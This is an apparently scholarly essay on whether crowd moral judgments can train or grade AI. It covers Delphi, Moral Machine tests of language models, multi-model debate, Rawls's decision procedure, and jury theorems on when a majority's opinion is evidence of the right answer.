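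The team conceded the point about the workers early and more fully than any other. In the preprint, they already acknowledged that the data mainly reflect English-speaking culture in the United States, and the 2025 abstract describes Delphi as predicting the judgments "of US participants". Their argument that morals and conventions can't be separated applies to wearing pajamas to a party, but not to a soy allergy. In response to the criticism about missing context, Jiang lists later systems that build on Delphi, including ClarifyDelphi, which generates questions for the user before giving a judgment.

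As a remedy, the team proposes collecting judgments from around the world. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist, points out in Nautilus that a model trained on a representative sample of humanity might well give more disturbing answers than one trained on Americans, who are probably more left-leaning than the world as a whole. Talat and colleagues doubt that a wider range of views would help a system that has to return one verdict. Both objections matter much less if Delphi only describes opinion, because recording widespread prejudice makes a survey more accurate, whereas repeating it makes moral advice worse.

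### Who answers for a verdict

A crowdworker who writes that it's rude to run a blender at five in the morning can be asked to defend that opinion. But the worker doesn't control how Delphi uses it, and probably doesn't know that it could affect a verdict about something else. Delphi can't defend its verdicts. Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi's verdicts are therefore presented as "the voice of the people", although no person, organisation or company has to answer for them.

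They worry most about someone building such a model into a larger system. European data protection law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but someone the system turned down might never find out that a moral verdict was involved. They suggest making technology safe without teaching it ethics. A seat belt prevents injuries without any model of right and wrong, and they would like AI systems to help people make decisions without one too.

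Jiang and colleagues don't reply to the seat belt argument directly, but the opening of the 2025 paper amounts to an answer. Companies already use AI to screen job applicants and drive cars, and the team thinks laws and human supervision can't keep up with the speed and scale of such systems, so the systems themselves need to take account of human values. They also accept that researchers have a responsibility to put concerns about risks to society ahead of research and deployment. They don't say who should answer for a harmful verdict. They have done less to address this claim than the others, although users can trace how Delphi-Hybrid reached an answer.

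For the demo, the answer was fairly obvious, because AI2 ran the website, got the complaints and fixed what it could. It's less obvious for anyone who downloads Delphi, which the team has released along with its data. Other researchers have already used it to steer agents in text-based games and to make chatbots safer, and the people who use those programs won't see the disclaimers on AI2's website.

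Talat and colleagues also objected that the preprint was written almost entirely by computer scientists and dismissed the use of established ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic". Allen and Karlan made the same complaint, and added that the preprint's authors seemed unaware of two decades of work on combining rules with learning from examples. By contrast, the 2025 paper has a philosopher, Regina Rini, among its authors and presents Delphi as an application of John Rawls's ideas.

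### Rawls's competent judges

Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's method to Rawls's "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). They say that looking for patterns in many people's judgments was unrealistic with the technology of the time, and that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it possible.

Their account leaves out how particular Rawls was about whose judgments should count. He wanted them to come from competent judges, by which he meant ordinary people with certain qualities instead of experts in ethics. A competent judge:

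1. is at least normally intelligent
2. knows the everyday facts about the world, and the facts of the case in question
3. looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own prejudices
4. has a sympathetic understanding of the interests that are in conflict.

Even a competent judge's opinions didn't all qualify. Rawls used only considered judgments, which had to meet further conditions. The Norm Bank meets some of them:

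| Rawls's condition | The Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain from the judgment or to fear because of it | Largely met, as workers judge strangers or invented characters |
| The case is a real conflict of interests | Partly met, as some situations come from real people and others are invented |
| The judge first looks into the facts carefully, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side | Not met, as workers read a short text, often by one party to the conflict |
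| The judge feels certain | Unknown for most labels |
| Competent judges at other times and places reach the same judgment | Mostly unchecked, as one worker supplied most of the labels |
| The judge decides intuitively, without consciously applying a principle | Partly met, but many workers were writing rules or stories to fit them |

Crowdworkers may well be competent judges in Rawls's sense, since he didn't require unusual wisdom. But nobody checked whether they were, and the work was not designed to produce considered judgments. Someone who reads one sentence about a quarrel and writes a rule fit for a five-year-old can't inquire much into it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of judges in earlier small-scale versions of Rawls's procedure. They reply that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, and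 that such studies reliably describe patterns in moral judgment.

That reply supports Delphi as a description, but Rawls was looking for a reasonable way to decide between competing interests. He set conditions on the judges so that their judgments would be good evidence. If Delphi is purely descriptive, those conditions don't matter much, but then Rawls's authority doesn't support it either.

Rawls's procedure also differs from Delphi in its order and its result. Rawls started with judgments of particular cases and looked for explicit principles that would yield the same judgments when applied. Most of the Norm Bank comes from rules that workers wrote, so much of the generalising happened before training began. Delphi then produces more verdicts but no principles, so Fraser and colleagues had to use questionnaires to look for any. This matters for the objection about debate because people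 can argue about a stated principle, test it on hard cases and reject it, but they can't do the same with Delphi's 11 billion parameters.

### Going back and forth

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium. You begin with the judgments you feel surest of and look for principles that explain them. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, you change whichever seems less convincing, and you continue until your judgments and principles agree.

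Suppose you believe that people must always keep their promises. You then hear of someone who broke a promise to meet a friend for lunch because they were driving an injured stranger to hospital. You're sure they did nothing wrong, so you add an exception to the principle. Now suppose you believe in equal treatment, but have always thought it fine for your uncle to refuse foreign tenants. You might keep the principle and decide that you were wrong about your uncle. The number of people who agree with you doesn't matter in either case.

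Jiang and colleagues state that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium". They offer it as a foundation for the half that starts from judgments, and the two repairs, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid, as first steps towards the other half. This describes Delphi fairly but overstates what the repairs do. Delphi+ never used a principle to overrule the crowd. Delphi-Hybrid has ten rules, but they stay the same however badly they fit a case. When Delphi-Hybrid drops one of Delphi's verdicts, Delphi itself doesn't change, so it will make the same mistake the next time someone asks it directly.

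## Scoring language models by their agreement with crowd judgments

Jiang and colleagues used crowd judgments both to train Delphi and to grade it. Most researchers who study general-purpose language models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, don't train them, so they use crowd judgments only for grading. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' answers with reference answers, many of which came from crowdworkers.

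The Moral Machine suits tests of how closely language models agree with crowd judgments because its method can generate any number of new dilemmas, and its results can be summarized as nine average effects to compare with a model's.

### Four models, then fifty-two

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) turned the website's drawings into text dilemmas, each describing who would die and who would survive in two cases. The model had to choose which case was "better for autonomous driving". OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 each got 50,000 dilemmas, and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 10,000 because it cost more to run.

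Takemoto calculated the nine effects for each model and measured their distance from the effects for the website's visitors. The two OpenAI models were the closest and PaLM 2 was the furthest. GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as the visitors, but stronger ones. Takemoto suggests that training may reward models for confident predictions, and that models may have learned exaggerated versions of Western preferences from Western texts.

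Llama 2 chose one of the two cases only 80 percent of the time, and a larger version almost never did. Takemoto excluded the unclear answers and left out the larger version. The method requires this because it calculates effects from choices. However, the exclusions repeat a problem with the Moral Machine website, which gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray found that most people preferred equal treatment when they could ask for it, but the scoring does not count a model's refusal to rank people as agreement with them.

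*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. Scores are distances from the crowd's judgments, so 0 would be a perfect match. GPT-4 versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the largest Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.7 or 0.8. Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, and two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family scored about 2.0.

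Larger models tended to be closer to the visitors. Among the models whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54. Newer versions weren't reliably closer. For example, the distance for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1.

Takemoto took closeness to the visitors' decisions as a sign that a model might be suitable for driverless cars. The published version of *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* goes further and says its study shows that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions", but the study shows only that their decisions were closer to the visitors'. Both papers also criticise the models for favouring women more strongly than the visitors did, and cite the German rule against distinguishing between people by age or gender. But the visitors' preferences break that rule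 too, so the criticism relies on a standard that closeness to the visitors doesn't measure.

### Nine gaps in one number

The measure is the Euclidean distance, which extends the ordinary distance between two points on a map to nine dimensions. For each feature, you subtract the visitors' effect from the model's and square the result. You then add up the squares and take the square root. Here is the calculation for six of the nine features, using rounded figures for GPT-4 from Ahmad and Takemoto:

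| Preference | Visitors | GPT-4 | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Legal crossing over illegal | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Females over males | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 |

The squares add up to 0.61, and the square root is 0.78. This is at the top of the range the paper gives for GPT-4 over all nine features, so rounding probably exaggerates some of the gaps.

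The calculation counts gaps of the same size equally. GPT-4 agrees with the visitors about humans and pets, though more emphatically, and disagrees with them about fitness, but each difference adds 0.09.

A model that followed the German rule would also do no better than GPT-4. Suppose it ignored age, social status, fitness and gender, and matched the visitors exactly on the other five features. The visitors' effects for the four ignored features are about 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its distance would be √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), about 0.62. The best of the 52 real models had a distance of 0.6.

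Matching the visitors' average is also a strange target for a single machine. An effect of 0.6 for humans over pets means that visitors spared the humans about 80 percent of the time and the pets about 20 percent. A model that always spares the humans gives the majority's answer every time, but its effect is 1, which is 0.4 away from the visitors'. To match them exactly, it would have to let people die to save pets in about one dilemma in five. Few visitors would want a car to do that, and many who sometimes chose the pets would not want it either. Takemoto's finding that models are more uncompromising than people therefore compares one decision-maker with the average of millions of people, many of whom may be just as uncompromising individually.

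The models are also scored against a global average, although the Moral Machine found large differences between countries. Both papers acknowledge this, and the later one cites research in which models' moral biases varied with the language of the question. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of language. Its collection of more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem is the largest dataset that Snoswell and colleagues found.

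### Five models try to agree

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested whether discussion would bring models' judgments closer to those of the Moral Machine's visitors. They gave 1,000 dilemmas to five models, including xAI's Grok 4 Fast and a 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen. Each model voted privately and gave its reasons. If the models disagreed, they read one another's arguments and debated for up to five rounds.

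The models reached unanimity in 947 dilemmas, including 364 that needed no debate. But their group decisions were further from the visitors' decisions than their private votes had been. The mean absolute difference is the average size of the nine gaps, regardless of direction. (For the six features in the table above, it would be 0.32.) It rose from 0.209 for the private votes to 0.315 for the group decisions.

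The models' votes changed most on humans and pets, where their private votes had almost matched the visitors' choices. After the debates, the models nearly always saved the humans. Todorov and colleagues use the term norm collapse for this change from varied, moderate preferences to a simple rule. Models that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing their votes compared with those in the majority. Qwen started closest to the visitors and changed its vote most often, in 34 percent of dilemmas, and it ended up about as far from them as the others. The group did move closer to the visitors on gender and age, and it debated age longer than any other feature.

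Some of this change would probably have happened without any debate, because combining votes makes a group look more extreme than its members even if nobody changes their mind. The comparison is between 5,000 separate votes and 1,000 group decisions. If five models each independently save the humans 80 percent of the time, a majority vote among them saves the humans 94 percent of the time, and the effect rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

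The result for legality also looks wrong. The group's effect is around −0.6, which would mean that it usually spared people crossing illegally. But in a debate reproduced in the paper, all five models end up sparing the people who crossed legally. Qwen is the only model that first votes to save the children who crossed illegally, yet the only one whose private votes show a preference for people crossing legally. The sign may therefore be reversed. The main finding holds without this feature, as the average gap across the other eight features still rises from 0.14 to 0.23.

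Todorov and colleagues explicitly decline to call the group's decisions morally worse, because there is no ground truth to check them against. This is more careful than calling larger models better at ethics. Always saving a human over a cat may lose nuance, but many people would call it the right answer.

### Why a matching verdict proves little

Snoswell and colleagues argue that, outside extreme cases, researchers can't obtain a moral ground truth and should stop looking for one. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. Any single answer would depend on how a researcher combined people's views, and the combined view can be inconsistent even if each person's view is consistent.

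They also object to what the tests leave out. Researchers asked models for verdicts in 68 of the 69 papers, but only three papers included a test of whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Researchers asked for justifications in 33 papers but never checked whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict. Nearly all the papers use fixed sets of questions, which newer models may have seen in training.

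The scenarios also come with the relevant facts already picked out. A typical one mentions that the pedestrian is elderly and the light is red because those facts matter to the question. Someone in a real situation has to notice them among hundreds of facts that don't matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work and then grading the model on the last 1 percent. By their count, only one paper gave models unsorted information.

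They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, which they break down into four questions:

- Are its verdicts within an acceptable range?
- Can it give adequate reasons for them?
- Does it treat similar cases alike?
- Are its mistakes reasonable ones?

Checking whether a model treats similar cases alike requires no outside standard, but somebody still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. Accepting a range of answers instead of a single right one reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

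### Leaving the clues out

The same three researchers and two colleagues built a test along these lines in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026). They gave six models short stories and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, explain how much each one mattered and why, give an overall judgment, and name any further information that would help.

The first experiment used 12 stories from existing research, including *Moral Stories*. The researchers also collected answers from 22 members of the public and kept the best answer to each story. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues also used to score kidney patients.

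For the second experiment, the team adapted 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters.

On the task of spotting relevant features, the estimates translate into these chances that a rater would prefer a model's answer to one from the public:

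| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

With the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. With the new stories, three of the six models did worse at spotting relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighing them. None of the six differed clearly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

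Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which is true for Claude and DeepSeek but too strong for the models as a group. The changes are also fairly small, since even Claude would win about two comparisons in five. The new stories contained irrelevant details and also couldn't have been in the models' training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from each difference. The raters also changed, from mostly North American in the first experiment to mostly British in the second.

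The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognise a better answer. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer, which favours the humans.

Kilov and colleagues argue that a system that predicted how people answer arithmetic questions, mistakes included, wouldn't be good at arithmetic. Their raters judge the quality of reasoning instead of supplying verdicts, which is an improvement because people can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject. But the final score still depends on which answers a crowd prefers, and they acknowledge that writing style may have influenced the raters.

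### Advice that people rate highly

Other researchers have similarly compared models with human moral advisers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared a model's moral advice with an expert ethicist's and state their result in the title, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. Snoswell and colleagues report that people in several such tests rated models' moral reasoning at least as highly as human reasoning.

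"Perceived" is an important qualification, because advice can seem expert when it is fluent, patient and well organised. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, with that of its writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. To reduce this problem, the researchers first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

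High ratings are reasonable evidence that people find the advice useful, but weaker evidence that it is right, especially if raters give higher scores to advice they already agree with.

### Agreement as a minimum check

Comparing a model with people can still reveal its mistakes. In Takemoto's test, PaLM 2 stood out because it slightly preferred to save the smaller group. Takemoto then gave it dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians, the law played no part and the car didn't swerve, and asked for its reasons. It often replied, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", when its choice would kill more. Its disagreement with Moral Machine visitors had exposed a mistake about the facts of the dilemma, which Takemoto could find without assuming that the visitors were right about everything.

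Snoswell and colleagues allow for this kind of check. Although they reject ground truth, they make an exception for extreme cases and want verdicts to fall within an acceptable range. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

A check like this would work better with questions on which nearly everyone agrees, like the deliberately easy scenarios in the ETHICS dataset, than with the Moral Machine's dilemmas. It should also be pass or fail. Someone should investigate a model that rates killing for convenience as acceptable, but a distance of 0.7 from the visitors' judgments instead of 0.9 is no reason to prefer one model over another for use in a car.

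A high score would not establish much either. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Those earlier researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content. A useful check would therefore include several wordings of each question. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would need their own tests, particularly because updates sometimes moved models further from people's answers.

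## When a majority's moral opinion is evidence of the right answer

Agreement with a crowd is a reason to trust a system only if there is some reason to trust the crowd. There are two main arguments for doing so. On the epistemic argument, many people's judgments are evidence of the right answer, as the guesses at the Plymouth show were evidence of the ox's weight. On the preference argument, an outcome is legitimate if people reached it by a fair procedure, even if nobody can say whether it was right. Here are the four systems to which someone might apply these arguments:

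| | Moral Machine voting system | Kidney exchange | Food donation | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should the car do? | Which of two patients should get the kidney? | Which of two organisations should get the food? | Mostly: what rule of thumb does this situation bring to mind? |
| Who answered | 1.3 million website visitors | 289 crowdworkers | 23 people involved in the service | Crowdworkers, mostly white Americans |
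| How the team merged the answers | Averaged the visitors' preference vectors | Fitted one set of scores to everyone's choices | Took a weighted Borda count of 23 models | Trained one model on all the labels |
| What the output decides | Who dies, if engineering and law give no answer | Which of several equally large sets of transplants goes ahead | The order of a dispatcher's list | What a visitor reads, or which option other software picks |
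| What "accuracy" meant | 98.2%: the fast method agrees with a slower vote among the same models | No accuracy score | 83%: a person's model predicts that person's new answers | 92.8%: other crowdworkers accept the verdict |

None of these figures measures whether a system's answers are right. Any reason to let the crowd's answers decide a moral question has to come from one of the two arguments.

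### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem, a proof about how often a majority is right. Suppose jurors are choosing between two verdicts, one of which is correct, and each has a 60 percent chance of voting for the correct one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one juror's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.

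With three jurors, the chance that all of them are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. The same calculation works for larger juries and for worse jurors:

| Number of jurors | Majority is right if each juror is 60% reliable | Majority is right if each juror is 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
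| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large crowd of slightly good judges is almost always right, and a large crowd of slightly bad ones is almost always wrong. To use the theorem in favour of a moral majority, you need four premises:

1. There is a correct answer, which doesn't depend on the vote.
2. Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The judges' mistakes are largely independent.
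4. The question includes what matters to the answer.

### Whether there is a correct answer

Some critics of jury theorems say that political choices are about values or preferences, so there is no truth for voters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, reply that whether there is a truth to find depends partly on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to report a preference, while whether membership is "better" for the country seems to be a question of fact. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, which could be read either way.

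The Moral Machine has the same ambiguity. Its visitors read the question "What should the self-driving car do?", but Noothigattu and colleagues describe them as choosing the outcome they prefer, so the same click can be read as a moral judgment or a preference.

Delphi is a mixed case because so much of the Norm Bank concerns manners. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention the view that some objective facts are specific to a group, which is plausible for manners. If nearly everyone in Vietnam thinks it's rude to greet people with a kiss on the cheek, then it is rude there, and a survey is about the best evidence you could have. The survey has to ask the right people, though, and Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India is what you would expect from asking Americans. Whether it's okay to kill a bear to please a child doesn't seem to depend on local opinion.

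### Whether people are more often right than wrong

Moral Machine visitors split about 80 to 20 between people and pets, and about 55 to 45 between females and males. If every visitor were 60 percent reliable on every question, a million votes would always split about 60 to 40. Their reliability, if that is the right word, must therefore vary between questions, and the theorem needs it to be above half on each question separately. Visitors would split 55 to 45 if they were 55 percent reliable, but also if they were 45 percent reliable and most of them were wrong, so we can't tell from the split which is true.

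There is some direct evidence that these visitors can be wrong. They favoured high-status characters in their clicks but mostly chose equal treatment on the sliders. If there is a right answer about social status, at least one of those results is wrong, although hundreds of thousands of people contributed to each.

Dietrich and Spiekermann cite a theoretical argument that people can't be systematically worse than chance, since anyone who noticed that they were could do better by reversing all their judgments. This works for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, but it works badly for moral prejudice, because no later observation shows whether the judgment was right. A slaveholder could be wrong all his life without seeing any result that he would accept as a correction.

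Even with competent voters, a larger group can do worse if the new members are much less reliable than the old ones. If one expert is right 90 percent of the time and two people who are right 55 percent of the time join, the majority of the three is right only 75 percent of the time. If a panel of surgeons were that much better than the public at judging kidney patients, adding the 289 crowdworkers would make the decision worse. The same reasoning supports the food donation participants, who gave the staff extra votes because the staff knew the whole operation.

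### Whether their mistakes are independent

People can make the same mistake without talking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that anything that influences all the voters, including the evidence they share, makes their votes less independent. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security video, most jurors will get the case wrong, and adding jurors won't help.

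Suppose that three-quarters of moral questions are straightforward, and each judge gets them right 70 percent of the time. The remaining quarter are misleading, perhaps because everyone grew up with the same prejudice, and each judge gets them right 30 percent of the time. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example, but the crowd does much less well:

| Number of judges | Majority is right if mistakes are independent | Majority is right if a quarter of questions mislead everyone |
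|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1.3 million | Practically 100% | 75% |

The large crowd gets all the straightforward questions right and all the misleading ones wrong. More generally, Dietrich and Spiekermann think it's reasonable to expect larger groups to be more reliable, but not to expect a huge group to be infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that some theorems even favour a small group over a large one.

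This is a serious problem for the Moral Machine, whose visitors all had to choose between the same drawings of executives and homeless people. Its 1.3 million voters may provide no more evidence of the right answer than a few hundred would.

Delphi's 1.7 million judgments are even less independent, because one worker's rule, which is a single opinion, can appear in the training data six times. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers may share prejudices that a model will learn.

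The workers who corrected Delphi's answers for Delphi+ shared another influence, because they all started from Delphi's answer. Earlier researchers, whom Dietrich and Spiekermann cite, worked out what happens when voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose Delphi is wrong and each worker would notice 60 percent of the time if they thought about it. If a fifth of them leave the answer as it is without thinking, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent will correct it, so a majority vote among many workers would keep the mistake. With workers this reliable, that happens once more than one in six leave the answer unchanged without thinking. Nobody knows how many did.

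### What the question leaves out

In a dilemma between a child and a pensioner, Moral Machine visitors had to choose which one to spare, so they could not vote for the car to ignore age. If ignoring age is the right answer, more voters would only give a more precise estimate of which wrong answer people prefer.

Adding the missing option wouldn't have made the epistemic argument harder to use. With three or more options, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain, a judge doesn't have to be right more than half the time, only more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If equal treatment is the right answer, and 40 percent of judgments favoured it while 30 percent favoured each age group, a large crowd's most common answer would almost certainly be the right one.

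People who design a survey also decide which facts the participants can consider. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) illustrates how much this matters with a program that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a social media site. The paper lists six facts about the post and treats three as morally relevant: it shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. The facts it treats as irrelevant include the name of the person who posted it and the time of day.

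Even then, the answer depends on how you combine the facts. If you count the considerations for each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If you judge each option by one decisive fact, both could be judged wrong, because removing the photograph suppresses history and keeping it exposes a child. A programmer has to choose between these methods before consulting anyone's opinion.

The Moral Machine team similarly chose the features, and Noothigattu and colleagues chose to combine them in a weighted sum. The visitors' answers only set the weights. A visitor who thinks the decision should depend on who created the risk, or on whether the carmaker skimped on the brakes, cannot express that view through the answers.

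### Washing out moral mistakes

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why a machine that learns ethics from people might become better at it than they are. First, combining many people's views may produce a system that is morally better than any individual, for instance because individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". Second, a program might find general principles in people's judgments that nobody had noticed, which could then improve our own moral intuitions.

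The claim about mistakes is cautious because it covers only "idiosyncratic" ones, which differ from person to person, such as a grudge against cyclists or a stray click. Pooling removes these mistakes but not the ones most people share. The mistakes that critics worry about, like prejudice against poor or homeless people, are mostly shared.

Conitzer and colleagues also note that a learning algorithm's output may contradict some of the labels it was trained on. This could have happened with Delphi. If one worker labelled gratitude for a gift as bad and hundreds of others labelled similar acts as good, the trained model would probably label it as good too. To check whether this happens in general, new workers could rate both Delphi's verdicts and the original labels without knowing which is which. If they preferred Delphi's verdicts, training would have removed some individual errors, at least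 by the new workers' standards.

In the same paper, Conitzer and colleagues discuss errors that averaging wouldn't remove. Changing how a dilemma is described, or the order in which dilemmas appear, can consistently change people's answers. The researchers say that a moral AI should reproduce these effects if the aim is to predict people's judgments, and should perhaps avoid them if the aim is to make coherent judgments. If everyone in a crowd reads the same wording, they are all subject to the same effect, so averaging preserves it. This is a good reason to be careful with both the Moral Machine clicks, which come from one format, and Bigman and Gray's survey, where a change in wording moved some answers by more than 20 points.

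### Who had a vote

The preference argument avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need a correct answer. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the procedural justification, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them and that AI designers have no right to impose their own ethics on everyone else. But the procedure then has to be fair, and Baum points out that designers must first decide whose views count, how to identify those views, and how to combine them. Voters can't make these choices because somebody has to set up the first vote. For example, women first got the vote in the United States because men voted to give it to them.

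A driverless car's decisions affect everyone who uses a road, but the Moral Machine's voters were whoever found the website, and most of them were in their twenties or thirties. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, according to Baum. The preference for sparing the young disadvantages old people, who rarely visited the site. The older people who did vote also leaned towards sparing the young, which supports the preference a little, but they had chosen to visit a website about crashes and may not represent other people their age.

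Delphi's case is worse because its crowdworkers were nearly all American, while anyone in the world could ask it about their own life. The food donation project did best at including the people its decisions affected, although those who ate the food had no vote.

People could also manipulate an AI that follows a society's views by changing the society itself. Baum considers such attempts in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. He suggests that the risk of manipulation is a reason to consider alternatives to social choice.

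### Whether they knew what the vote was for

Moral Machine visitors answered a survey, and Noothigattu and colleagues later reused their answers as votes. Most people would object if a government declared that an old opinion poll had been an election, even if the poll was accurate.

The workers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules were in a similar position, since the dataset came out a year before Delphi. Of the groups in the table, only the food donation participants clearly knew they were helping to build a system that would act on their answers.

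People who don't know that their answers will decide anything have no reason to exaggerate their views, whereas a majority that does know might exaggerate to cancel out a minority's influence. So a survey with an undisclosed purpose may give better evidence of what people think than a ballot would, though a ballot gives them more authority over the result.

Even a well-informed voter may give different answers depending on how her views are measured. Baum describes an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. If a car learns her values by watching her drive, it will speed, but if it asks her how people ought to drive, it will save energy. Either could reflect her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 percent, which makes future benefits worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes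 them worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates.

### What a vote shouldn't decide

Combining the answers is also difficult because some people hold what Baum calls protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. One person may believe that nobody should ever be free to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If an AI gives both values infinite weight, it can't resolve the conflict, and if it gives them finite weights, it misrepresents both people. A preference vector has finite weights, so the car system misrepresents people with protected values. It would treat a person who thinks that a human life must never depend on social status as someone with a mild or strong preference for equality, and average that preference with everyone else's.

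Many people would say that a vote shouldn't settle whether people have equal status. The procedural argument supports this view, since a vote is fair partly because an executive's ballot counts for no more than a homeless person's. If voters then decide that cars should sacrifice the homeless person, they deny the equality that helps make their vote fair. The German rule against distinguishing between victims by personal features protects people from such a decision, whatever the majority wants.

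The Delphi team also kept some questions from the crowd, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of crowdworkers' answers as the standard for its human-rights test. This was sensible, but it's hard to reconcile with one of the reasons Jiang and colleagues give for learning from the crowd, namely that this lets researchers minimise the role of their own values.

Seth Baum rejects a similar argument, which he calls the abstention justification. Some designers would rather leave ethics to society than work it out themselves, but they still have to choose who votes, how, and on what, and those choices can change the result more than the votes do. He thinks a weaker form of the procedural justification survives, because asking the public reduces how far designers impose their views. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree that the moral choices only move to another part of the system, and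 add that they often become harder to see there. By contrast, a written rule that cars should protect children first is easy to find and argue about.

### Getting from "most people think" to "it is"

Another objection is that, even with the best crowd and procedure, facts about opinions alone cannot establish what people ought to do. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume.

This is correct as a point about logic, but evidence doesn't have to prove what it supports. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees doesn't prove that you have a fever, because the thermometer might be broken, but it's still good evidence if thermometers are usually right. Likewise, a widely shared moral judgment can be fallible evidence if people are usually right about questions of that sort.

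Agreement is stronger evidence when people judge independently. Suppose you have no idea whether an act is wrong, and five people who are each 60 percent reliable all say that it is. If they judged independently, each answer multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5⁵ to 1, a probability of about 88 percent. If all five are repeating what the same teacher told them, you have in effect asked one person, and the probability is 60 percent.

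Agreement that murder is wrong is stronger evidence than past agreement that slavery was acceptable. People in many societies that had little contact with one another have condemned murder, and nearly everyone benefits from the rule against it. Many defenders of slavery profited from it, which gave them a common reason to be wrong, and they didn't count the opinions of the people they enslaved. For much the same reason, Rawls excluded judges with something to gain.

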